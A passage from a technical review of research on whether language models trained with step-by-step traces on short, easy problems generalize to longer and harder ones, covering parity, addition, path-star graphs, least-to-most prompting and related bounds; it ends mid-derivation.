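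Training consisted of 30 updates, each using 128 problems with five attempts per problem, and only a correct final answer earned a reward. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. For sequences, length means both the number of operations and the initial size of the structure, so a problem with 30 operations also starts with about 30 items. The first two kinds of hardness therefore increase together, and the results don't separate their effects.

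Training on single insertions barely helped with sequences of insertions, while training on those sequences improved both. When insertions and deletions alternated at random, training on single operations gave little or no gain on sequences. Two other models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern.

The gap was largest for segment trees. To build one, the model repeatedly splits a list in half, summarizes the pieces and merges the summaries, so it has to retrieve results it wrote much earlier. All versions were almost perfect on the individual operations. On whole trees, the accuracy of the version trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. The version trained on whole trees did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

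He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. Let ε be the error rate on single operations, as they occur in training, and T the number of steps in a sequence. Then

$$P(\text{wrong final answer}) \le C_T \cdot \varepsilon$$

The coverage factor C_T is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a situation arises over a whole correct sequence to how common it is in training. It is normally at least T. With ε at 0.1% and 30 steps, the bound is 3% if training contains every situation in the right proportion, but 30% if some situation is ten times too rare. In branching tasks such as segment trees, several operations can be available at once. This never happens in training on single operations, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee any accuracy on whole sequences. It is easier to infer single-operation accuracy from whole-sequence accuracy, because every sequence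 begins with a single operation. If a mistake on that operation can't be undone, a model that usually gets whole sequences right must usually get that operation right too.

These results suggest that a model should practise short complete runs of the parity task rather than practise the rule's four cases separately. This weakens the case for supervision only slightly, since short complete instances are the kind people can label.

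### Shifted structures and unseen skills

He and colleagues also changed the shape of the problems while keeping the required skills the same. They made search trees more lopsided or more balanced than in training. Models also built networks by linking two items whenever their values differed by more than a threshold, which was 30 in training and 10 or 50 in the tests. Models trained on composed tasks beat the untrained model in every case, but the gains were smaller on lopsided trees and sparse networks. Lopsided trees have longer branches, so part of this change in shape may again be an increase in the number of steps.

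They then tested the model on tasks that need skills missing from its training. Some extended the trees and networks from one dimension to two, so that the model had to split points along a chosen dimension or calculate distances in a plane. Others disguised the problems as stories about clinic appointments or space travel. The model improved only a little on these tasks. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks helped much more, so the model could learn the missing skills but didn't pick them up from practising the other tasks.

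Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison in mathematics, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems in each setting. The two studies differ in tasks and measures, but they rank the kinds of transfer in much the same order:

| What changes in the test | He and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances of the trained task | Large gains up to length 30, with accuracy falling as length grows | +53 points on logic puzzles, +8 on geometry |
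| Skills trained separately must work together | Little or no gain on mixed sequences | Usually +6 points or less, +15 for the best pair |
| Same skills, different structure | Gains in every case, of varying size | Not tested |
| A skill or strategy missing from training | Small gains | Accuracy mostly near zero |

Even the first row has exceptions, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid's method does this by repeating a single step, replacing the larger number with the remainder after division. But accuracy on the hardest level stayed at 3%, even after training on the four levels below it. Problems at that level have larger answers and so larger numbers, which also makes each division harder.

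In the last row, the test problems look like the training problems but need a different idea. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can do case by case. The corresponding test problem is to count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. The quick solution is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. Training mostly failed to produce such shortcuts. In one task, matrix rank, it raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind of problem but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that needed a new approach.

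Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create new plans out of known steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that models can use it to acquire new skills by composing ones they already have. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model that first learned chains of elementary rewriting steps. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, by contrast, the ability to combine 119 programming operations already appeared during supervised training. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse composition with success on longer problems. All of these studies concern new arrangements of steps the model has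 already learned, so they don't show that it could supply a step it hasn't learned.

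## Learning the step from worked easy instances

The third premise is that training on easy instances finds the step function, which depends heavily on what the labels cover. Gradient descent can't realistically learn to solve some simple multi-step problems from final answers alone, but it easily learns to solve them from examples that include the intermediate steps.

### Why final answers can carry almost no signal

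The standard example is a harder version of parity in which only a fixed subset of the bits counts, and the learner isn't told which ones. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets.

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the average error, so it needs partly right solutions to have lower error than wrong ones, and for parity they don't. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, and the model computes the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4. Its answer is right exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens in half of all strings, so it does no better than guessing even though it uses two of the three correct bits. The same is true for any two different subsets of bits, however much they overlap.

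*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) starts from a known bound on how much the gradient depends on which subset of bits is correct. If N subsets are possible, the part that depends on the correct one has a variance of at most F²/N, where F limits how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. For subsets of 32 out of 64 bits, that part is typically less than a billionth of F, so small errors in the gradient can hide it completely. The paper extends the argument from an average over all strings to a finite training set, though the guarantee is weaker when the set is small.

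These proofs allow for the worst possible errors in the gradient and apply only to learners that receive nothing but averaged gradients. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the subset from roughly as many examples as there are bits. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, add that gradient descent on a few examples at a time can also learn parities if it starts from specially designed weights. So the final answers contain enough information to identify the subset, but ordinary training can't extract it.

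### What labels on the steps change

Now suppose each training example also gives the parity of the first two bits that count. There are only 2,016 possible pairs of bits. The right pair matches this label in every example, while any other pair matches about half the time, so a moderate number of examples is enough to identify the right pair. The next label also depends on just two values, each either an input bit or an earlier result.

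Wies and colleagues arrange such labels in a tree, first the parities of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. They prove that a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, can learn the task from these labels. The number of examples and weight updates it needs grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Without the labels, the number of updates grows exponentially. The proof requires a very wide network, and each label may depend on only a fixed number of earlier tokens, because the training needed grows exponentially with that number.

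During this training the network reads the correct earlier steps, whatever it would have written itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In use there is no teacher, and the network reads its own output. Wies and colleagues connect the two situations with a simple bound:

$$P(\text{wrong answer in use}) \le \sum_t P(\text{step } t \text{ wrong, given correct earlier steps})$$

If the network gets every step right when its inputs are correct, it never produces an incorrect input for itself. With 32 relevant bits there are 31 steps, so an error rate of 0.1% per step means at most 3.1% of answers are wrong.

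The result extends to every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, with the gates of a circuit as the labelled steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can learn some of these problems from final answers alone. This separation is stronger than the one for parity because it doesn't depend on a weakness of gradient descent. Wies and colleagues also trained transformers about the size of BERT-base, an early Google language model. With 32 input bits, the model had learned nothing after more than two million training iterations without step labels, but it learned the task easily with them.

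Kim and Suzuki prove something similar for a one-layer transformer. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples for d bits, a single weight update is enough. They also trained such models on 64-bit strings in which 32 bits counted, using 100,000 examples:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | Error stays at chance level |
| Step labels, model reads its own earlier steps | Steps improve, but the answer stays at chance and training becomes unstable |
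| Step labels, model reads correct earlier steps | Solved |
| Step labels, model reads its own earlier steps, with a filter | Solved |

The filter also runs the model on random unlabelled strings. If a step gives nearly the same output for all of them, it can't be computing a parity, and the filter blocks the steps that depend on it. The model therefore learns the tree one level at a time. Without a control like this, errors in the early steps overwhelm the training signal for the later ones.

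The theorem, though, is weaker evidence for the third premise than it seems. Kim and Suzuki give their transformer a fixed component that already computes the parity of any two bits it attends to. Training only has to find which two bits each step should attend to, and each step has its own weights for that, so learning seven steps does not help with learning an eighth.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing leads a one-layer transformer to a correct step-by-step solution of ordinary parity, where every bit counts. The paper also describes a transformer trained on "even pairs", the problem of deciding whether the first and last letters of a string match. Each step of parity requires only a comparison of two letters, so this model can solve parity without further training when it is applied repeatedly to the current state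 and the next letter.

### How many worked examples a long trace needs

Step labels make learning possible, but a long trace may still need many more examples than a short one. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Eran Malach bounds the number needed by giving every position of the trace its own predictor. If m(ε, δ) examples are enough to learn one predictor with error at most ε, except with probability δ, then m(ε/T, δ/T) examples are enough to meet the same limits for a whole trace of T tokens. A chain of linear predictors, each of which only weighs its inputs and adds them up, can carry out any computation that a computer performs efficiently, because each predictor takes the earlier outputs as input. A single linear predictor can't even compute the XOR of two bits.

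Learning this way requires labelled traces that show the intermediate steps. Malach's paper introduces "length complexity" for the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs, and shows that a shorter trace can make learning harder. If each step may combine up to k bits, a parity over n bits needs only about n/k steps, but the computation needed to learn a step by gradient methods grows exponentially with k. Malach also tested the approach by training a network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers using detailed traces. It got 96.9% of held-out products exactly right, although these were the same size as the products in training.

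Malach's separate predictors don't match language models, which reuse one rule at every position. Joshi and colleagues show that this reuse can make the number of examples independent of the length of the trace. A textbook counting argument explains why, at least when the learner chooses among a finite number N of possible rules. Take any rule that gets more than a fraction ε of whole traces wrong. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with all n training traces is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Adding up this chance over all N rules shows that, except with probability δ, every rule that fits the examples is good enough once

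$$n \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

This formula does not depend on the length of the trace. For ordinary parity, a rule assigns a new state to each of the four combinations of state and bit, so there are 16 possible rules. With ε and δ both at 1%, about 740 traces are enough, whether they have 40 steps or 4,000. If each of 40 positions had its own rule, there would be 16⁴⁰ possible combinations of rules, and the formula would give about 11,600 traces.

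Real models choose among infinitely many rules, so theorists replace ln N with other measures of how flexible a class of rules is. One of these, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if this dimension is finite, the number of labelled traces needed does not depend on their length, whereas the number of examples needed can depend on length when the learner sees only final answers. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds the same advantage for step labels when examples arrive one at a time, under a stricter condition on the rules. However, according to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, learning to write a trace is at least as hard as learning to predict a single token, so traces don't make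 the step itself any easier to learn.

These results assume that the previous tokens fully determine the next one. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) covers rules that give probabilities for the next token, as language models do. Its proof picks one random position from each training trace and learns to predict the token there. Learning this single-step task to within ε/M is enough to keep the total error of an M-step trace below ε. The general bound therefore requires more accurate steps as traces get longer, which usually takes more examples.

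### The hardest step decides

A trace that contains one very hard step doesn't help much, however easy the others are. *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable* (Yang, Li and Wipf, 2025) makes this precise for in-context learning, where a model learns a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If the examples show k steps, learning the whole task takes as many examples as learning the hardest step to a somewhat stricter accuracy. This holds only for fixed k, because the factor relating step errors to the final error can grow exponentially with k, and the transformer in the proof gets deeper with every step. The paper also proves that some tasks are unlearnable without a trace, but only for the learning method it analyses.

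In one test, GPT-4o saw ten examples of a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications on a pair of integers, and had to work out the operations and apply them to a new pair. When the examples showed the result of every operation, it succeeded on 97% of tasks with one operation and 56% of tasks with eight. When a task had only two operations but the examples hid the result between them, it succeeded on 35%. The model therefore did better with eight operations it could learn one at a time than with two it had to infer together. Its 56% success rate was still below the 78% expected from eight independent steps at 97% each. Repeated multiplication makes the numbers larger, which may account for some of the difference.

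Their parity experiment shows the effect more clearly. Each example in the prompt had ten bits, and the trace copied the bits that counted toward the parity and replaced the others with zeros. When four bits counted, the trace raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54% to 94%. When all ten counted, accuracy was 51% without the trace and 50% with it. In that case the first step only copies the input, and the second has to combine all ten bits at once.

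Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a general measure of how hard a step is to learn. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, taken together, reveal anything useful about the answer. The learner also gets the overall count of each kind of token for free. If 10 of 64 bits count towards a parity, the degree is 10, since any nine of them are equally compatible with both answers. (Ordinary parity gets the lowest possible score because the count of ones settles it, so globality doesn't explain why transformers struggle with that task.)

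The main example is a network of 2n points linked into either one ring or two separate rings of n points each. The input lists the links in random order, and the model must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A GPT-2-style model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

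Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove one direction, that a growing degree prevents learning, for a variant of the ring task and under technical assumptions. A corresponding theorem covers models that are allowed to write a trace but get no labels for its steps. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, but it still gets no training signal about what to write in them.

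A labelled trace has the score of its worst step, where each step may use the tokens written before it. Writing the running parity after each relevant bit lowers the score to 2, because each new state depends on the previous state and one bit. In the ring task, the trace can follow the links from the first point until it reaches the second point or returns to the start, which lowers the score to 3. Transformers learned both tasks with these traces. But if a parity trace for 32 relevant bits records only the state after 16 of them, the first step still has to combine 16 bits and the second 17, and gradient descent would struggle to learn either step.

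### Shortcuts through the correct answers

A drawback of teacher forcing is that correct earlier steps can give away the later ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) demonstrates this with the path-star task. Several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes, lead out from one start node. The model gets all the links in shuffled order, along with the start node and the last node of one arm (the target), and has to write out that arm from the start. In an example from *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), the start is 29, the target is 2 and the arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

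To choose 12, the model has to work backwards from 2 through 59 and 6. The later nodes are much easier. During training, the correct 12 is already in the context, so the model can look up the link from 12 to 6, then the one from 6 to 59, without considering the target. The paper that introduced the task calls this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Nearly all the training signal goes into learning this lookup. When the model has to generate a path itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it correctly, usually to the wrong end. More data doesn't help, because the lookup fits the later nodes in any amount of data.

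Average accuracy per token hides the problem. With five arms of five nodes each, including the start, a model that guesses the first node after the start and looks up the other three gets 80% of these tokens right on average, but gets the whole arm right only 20% of the time. This doesn't contradict the bound from Wies and colleagues, because the bound adds up the errors of all the steps, including the first, which is wrong 80% of the time. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how errors spread when the model has to continue from its own output, as one early mistake leads it into contexts that never occurred in training.

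The paper that introduced the task took the failure as evidence against next-token prediction as a way to learn planning. Frydenlund disagrees and blames the design of the task. He uses the term "supervision adulteration" for extra information in training that diverts the signal from the step the model should learn. His small transformers, trained from scratch on up to 100 million examples, failed in the standard setting even on graphs of nine nodes. He then changed the training in several ways:

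- He masked some of the correct earlier nodes or replaced them with random ones, so that a single lookup no longer worked.
- He trained the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm at each step, instead of predicting only the next one.
- He trained on branching trees and tested on the original stars.
- He let the query name any node on the arm as the target, not just the last.
- He mixed graphs of different sizes.

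Each of these made small graphs learnable, and some leave the shortcut fully available. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs smaller versions of the same search. To find 12, the model has to trace back only one link if the target is 6 instead of 2, and two links if the target is 59. These easy instances teach the backward step that the hard instance repeats, much as the third premise requires.

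The order of the trace matters too. If the model first writes the arm backwards, it can find each node with a single lookup from the one before, and it learns the task easily. But when Frydenlund let models list the arm's nodes in any order before answering, they didn't discover the backward order. This fits Abbe and colleagues' account, since in the forward order the first choice depends on almost the whole arm, and labelling the easy nodes after it doesn't make that choice easier.

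None of the remedies kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund has shown that next-token prediction can learn the task, which refutes the strongest version of the claim against it, but he has not shown that it can do so at a useful size. He also warns against drawing conclusions about planning in ordinary language from such a fragile task, in which the nodes have no meaning and the models are not pretrained.

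### Guarantees for the lengths seen in training

Most of these guarantees assume that the problems a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training examples, including in length. About 740 traces are enough for parity problems of 4,000 steps if those traces also have 4,000 steps. The formula does not guarantee that 740 traces of 40 steps are enough, because a rule can fit all of them and still go wrong at step 41. If each position has its own predictor, shorter traces provide no training for the later positions.

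Abbe and colleagues saw this happen in the ring task. They trained a model on traces that followed six links and tested it on problems that needed twelve, keeping the total number of points and links the same. The model soon reached perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on the longer paths, although each step was still a single lookup. A model trained with a different trace format, which let it see only the latest state, succeeded on the longer paths.

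## The first scratchpad tests on longer instances

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) named the scratchpad in *Show Your Work* and also tested it on problems longer than those in training. Language models of the time could write a program for a simple task but often couldn't predict that program's output, and GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. Nye and colleagues attributed these failures partly to the single forward pass. They left the model's design unchanged and trained models to write the intermediate steps as text before answering.

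### Addition, polynomials and programs

For addition, the scratchpad follows the school method. To add 29 and 57, the model writes four lines:

| Line of the trace | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | Copy the problem and set the carry to 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0 |
| 0 8 6 | Put the last carry in front |

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on nine- and ten-digit numbers. Without a scratchpad, even the largest model didn't learn the task, and every model failed completely on the longer numbers. With a scratchpad, models above a certain size could add numbers of the trained lengths, and accuracy on the longer ones kept improving as the models got bigger. This was early support for the repeated-step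 argument, though a ten-digit addition takes only two more steps than an eight-digit one.

To check whether the extra labels alone explained the gain, the researchers took models trained on scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training did not help significantly, so the models apparently had to write out the steps when answering.

The other two tasks didn't test length. For polynomials, a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned model from 31.8% to 50.7%. For Python programs, the scratchpad is a trace that alternates between the line being executed and the current values of the variables. On 374 programming tasks written by people, training with traces at first got 5.1% of test tasks correct, compared with 10.3% for training on outputs alone. The researchers then added about 17,000 programs that the model had written, with correct traces from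 a Python interpreter. The score with traces rose to 17.3%, while the score without them fell to 5.1%.

Training first on about 9 million single lines of code raised the score with traces further, to 23.4%. Practice on isolated steps helped here, unlike in He and colleagues' later experiments with data structures, perhaps because the model then practised whole traces. But the model could write only 512 tokens, and the researchers graded only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose correct traces fitted within that limit, which excluded the longest computations.

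### Worked examples in the prompt

Soon afterwards, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that models could write traces without fine-tuning when the prompt included a few worked examples. Two of its tasks were also tested on instances longer than those examples. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In the other, it reads who flips a coin and who doesn't, and decides whether the coin is still heads up, which is parity in everyday language. The examples had two words or two possible flips, and the longer instances had three or four.

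On the letter task, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters was nearly perfect on two-word names. It got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right, but it got none of the four-word names right without a trace. A version with 62 billion parameters got 59.6% and 13.4%, so scale helped here.

The drop from three words to four is too steep to come from a fixed chance of error per word, which would have left accuracy at about 93%. The format may be part of the reason, because the trace gives the last letter of each word in its own sentence but then joins all the letters in one step, which gets longer as the name does. The coin traces have the same weakness, because they list the people who flipped the coin, count them, and then call the count odd or even. Wording also mattered, since accuracy on the coin task ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on which researcher had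 written the examples.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced that growing final step. In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits a problem into a series of subproblems. It then solves them in order, with the earlier answers in its prompt. For the list "think, machine, learning", the worked example starts from the answer for "think, machine", which is "ke", and adds the "g" of "learning" to get "keg". This is the step function written out, with "ke" as the state and "learning" as the next piece of input. The chain-of-thought examples used the same lists but built "keg" from scratch. The researchers tested an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, on 500 lists of each length:

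| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Using eight chain-of-thought examples instead of two raised the score on twelve words only to 38.4%. If the risk of error were the same for every word, the scores on four words would predict 60% for chain of thought on twelve words and 83% for least-to-most prompting. Both did worse, but least-to-most prompting came much closer. Few of the errors with least-to-most prompting were wrong last letters. The model mostly dropped or doubled a letter while joining them, as when it had to add "w" to "dte" and wrote "dte" again. It could do the new part of each step but sometimes failed to copy the growing string of letters correctly.

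Zhou and colleagues got their best result on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. In the version that tests length, the action sequences are longer than those in the standard training set. Least-to-most prompting got 99.7% right, and chain of thought got 16.2%. However, the set-up removed some of the usual difficulties. The researchers chose examples that covered the meaning of all the commands, so no test command needed a new step. The model could write "LOOK" * 3 instead of three separate words, and a script expanded the result. They also gave the model the subproblems one at a time, so it didn't have to keep track of its progress through one long trace.

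### Fine-tuning on short strings and programs

Anil and colleagues studied length much more systematically. They measured it by the number of state changes, which can differ from the number of tokens. For example, computing the parity of a 30-bit string requires reading all 30 bits, but the running parity changes only at the ones.

They fine-tuned Google's LaMDA language models with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. For parity, they trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested on 3 to 40. (The paper's appendix gives the trained lengths as 3 to 20.) The second task, Boolean variable assignment, uses short Python programs whose variables are either true or false. One program might set a to True and b to False, then a to "a and b", then b to "not a". The model must give the value of the last variable assigned, which here is True. In the main version, almost every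 line affects the answer, so the model can't safely skip any. Training programs had 3 to 8 operations, and test programs had up to 19.

Without traces, the models were perfect or nearly perfect at the trained lengths and got rapidly worse beyond them. The largest model, with about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest, failed in the same way. The researchers also trained a model on programs with the lines in random order, which makes it impossible to work out the answer by running the program. On long programs, this model did about as well as the models trained with the lines in the right order.

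In another parity experiment, Anil and colleagues kept all strings at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect in that range and on average no better than chance outside it. This suggests that instead of learning the step function, they counted the ones all at once and learned separately which counts were odd. Such a model has no basis for classifying a string with 25 ones if it wasn't trained on that count. The models also seemed to work in parallel on programs. In a more varied set of programs, a model could handle more operations than in training as long as the longest chain of dependent operations was no longer than in training.

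Models with the same design, training data and accuracy on short strings could also differ greatly on long ones, depending on settings such as the learning rate. This is a problem for supervision, because someone who can label only short instances can't use them to tell which model to trust on long ones.

Fine-tuning on traces didn't solve the problem. For parity, the model wrote the state after every bit. For programs, it copied the program and added a comment after each line giving the variable's new value. Accuracy was again nearly perfect at the trained lengths and poor beyond them.

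### Distractors and errors in the early steps

Anil and colleagues first tested two technical explanations. LaMDA's positional encoding depends on the distance between tokens, and longer strings involve distances that never came up in training. Earlier research had also found that models trained to produce an end-of-sequence token tend to stop too soon on long problems. To remove both effects, the researchers padded each string and its trace with dummy tokens so that every problem had the same total length. Since the trace has one entry per bit, equal padding also keeps each bit at a fixed distance from its entry. The padding helped, but the models still did badly on strings with more real bits than in training.

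The errors also began too early to be explained by accumulating mistakes alone. On strings longer than any in training, the models made mistakes at early steps that they got right on shorter strings. Few errors could have accumulated by then, and the trace could not yet have ended too soon. The only difference was that the rest of the input contained more bits that the current step didn't need.

The researchers call these unneeded tokens distractors. To measure the effect of distractors, they trained models on padded parity problems with some of them masked. Suppose the string is 11011 and the model has written 100. To write the next state, it needs only the fourth bit and the last state. Masking the input leaves "x x x 1 x", and masking the trace leaves "x x 0". With both masks, the models also computed parity correctly on longer strings. Distractors in the input did more harm than those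 in the trace.

This fits the fourth premise, that the step must stay correct in the contexts that harder instances produce. But the masks made the task much easier by pointing to the right bit at every step, and keeping track of that bit gets harder as strings grow. The successful models had also trained with the masks on, so the experiment doesn't prove that the unmasked models had learned the correct rule and merely couldn't find its inputs.

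### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Traces worked much better when the model saw a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training. Anil and colleagues tested this on the coin version of parity, using a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters. Their traces updated the coin's state after every flip, whereas Wei and colleagues' traces counted the flips at the end. With short examples in the prompt, the model could write correct traces for up to 20 flips, though it also made errors.

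Each flip in the question had a number and a person's name, and the matching line of the trace repeated both. This probably made the right flip easier to find than a bit in a bare string. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because a model fine-tuned on coin traces, with no examples in its prompt, did better than the original model on short problems but worse on long ones. Its error rate per step jumped as soon as problems exceeded the trained length. When the researchers also put worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, the model did better than the original at both short and long lengths, and its error rate per step stayed roughly constant.

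On variable assignment, including examples during fine-tuning made little difference, and accuracy still fell on longer programs. Anil and colleagues suggest that the original model could already track coin flips over many steps, so fine-tuning only had to improve an existing skill, but it had to teach variable assignment from scratch. To check this, they rewrote the coin task in an artificial style that the original model handled badly, and fine-tuning with examples then failed on longer problems too. This supports their explanation, but they leave a rigorous test to future work.

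Their overall results were:

| Method | Trained or example lengths | Longer instances |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without traces | Nearly perfect | Poor |
| Prompting without traces | Poor | Poor |
| Fine-tuning with traces | Nearly perfect | Poor |
| Prompting with traces | Fair | Fair |
| Fine-tuning with traces and examples in the prompt | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect on coin flips, poor on programs |

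### Open questions and later models

These experiments didn't explain how the original model could find the right flip in a long list when models fine-tuned from the same kind of starting point could not. They also didn't explain why traces extended to longer numbers in addition but not to longer strings in parity. The parity test was more demanding, going up to about twice the trained length, and the trace formats differed. Each line of the addition trace rewrites the remaining problem without the digits already used, so the next digits are always the last ones left in each number. At each step of the parity trace, the model has to return to the original string and find a new position. Researchers later redesigned traces to make this search easier, and some of their models handled much longer instances.

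Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that write traces of many thousands of tokens, and frontier models can carry out far more dependent steps than the 20 coin flips of 2022. This doesn't show whether the models can handle longer traces than they were trained on, because outsiders usually don't know how long the training traces were. A model that tracks 100 flips correctly may have been trained on problems of that size.

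Models still fail on longer instances in tests where the trained length is known. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), which tested parity and variable assignment with integers, with up to 100 state updates, chain of thought generalized less well to longer instances than a method that repeatedly feeds a state back into the model. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested models on logical statements that needed longer proofs than those in training. Models with reasoning traces did well on broad, shallow sets of problems but did worse than models without traces on narrow, deep ones. One would expect the opposite from the repeated-step argument, since deep problems need the most steps.

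Larger models of fixed depth don't solve the problem either. In the experiments for *PAR* (2026), a method for training looped models, the S5 training lists had at most 16 rearrangements. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters stayed near chance on lists 16 times as long.

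## When harder instances produce unfamiliar intermediate states

Suppose a model learns to add lists of ten numbers between 1 and 99 by writing the running total after each number. No total in its training exceeds 990. The lists add up to 500 on average, and fewer than one in 300 ends above 750. Now the model gets a list of a hundred numbers. Each step still adds the next number to the total, but the total passes 1,000 after about twenty numbers and ends near 5,000, so roughly 80 of the 100 additions start from a total that never occurred in training.

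The fourth premise is that the step stays correct in such cases. A step-level distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that steps receive on hard instances and the inputs they received in training. The input to a step is everything the model reads while writing it, which includes the state, the next piece of the problem and all the surrounding text. The shift can take three forms, and hard instances often combine them:

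- New state values, such as a running total of 4,950.
- Familiar values in a longer or more cluttered context. In parity, this alone was enough to cause the early mistakes that Anil and colleagues found on long strings.
- New combinations of familiar parts. After 14,400 random steps of the S5 task, one for each possible pair of order and rearrangement, a model has almost certainly met every order and every rearrangement many times, but about 37% of the pairs have not occurred at all.

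Whether a state counts as new depends on how the model carries out the step. Adding 57 to 4,482 column by column takes the same digit sums and carry as adding 57 to 482, and the model only has to copy the extra 4. Very little in the long list is therefore new to a model that has learned column addition, but a model that has memorized whole sums has to handle something new in most steps.

### A bound with a term for the shift

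The shift appears as a separate term in a bound by Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. For each step i, let Qᵢ be the distribution of training examples for that step, and let Dᵢ be the distribution that correct solutions of the hard task produce. The gap between them is

$$\operatorname{disc}(D_i, Q_i) = \sup_{\psi}\,\big|\,\text{error of }\psi\text{ on }D_i - \text{error of }\psi\text{ on }Q_i\,\big|$$

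where ψ ranges over all the models that training could have chosen. In simplified form, the bound is

$$\text{error on the hard task} \le C\Big[\sum_i \text{training error}_i + \text{sampling error} + \sum_i \operatorname{disc}(D_i, Q_i)\Big]$$

The factor C grows with the number of tokens in each step but not with the number of steps. More training examples reduce the sampling error, but they don't reduce the gaps if they come from the same easy instances.

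Dᵢ contains only states from correct solutions, although the model reads its own trace at inference. As in Wies and colleagues' bound for teacher forcing, this is enough because the model's states are correct until its first wrong step.

The bound is very cautious because it uses the largest gap of any model in the class. A flexible class usually contains a model that adds correctly up to 990 and produces nonsense above that. That model makes the gap at the later steps as large as possible, even if the model found by training adds perfectly. So the bound gives no assurance about unseen totals, but it doesn't predict failure either. Something other than the training examples, such as the model's design or its pretraining, has to favour real addition over rules that fit only the small totals.

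### Turning 7 × 26 into familiar questions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, divide the work of a trace between two functions. An answer map takes a question and returns an answer. A chain rule takes the original question, together with all the questions and answers so far, and returns the next question. For 7 × 26, their chain rule asks four questions:

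| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 7 × 2 | 14 |
| 10 × 14 | 140 |
| 7 × 6 | 42 |
| 140 + 42 | 182 |

A model can therefore solve the problem after training only on one-digit products, multiplications by ten and additions.

Let f be the model's answer map and g the correct one. A wrong answer can change the questions that follow, so f and g may arrive at different final questions, Q_f and Q_g. With ℓ as the loss, which measures how far apart two answers are, Zhang and colleagues show that

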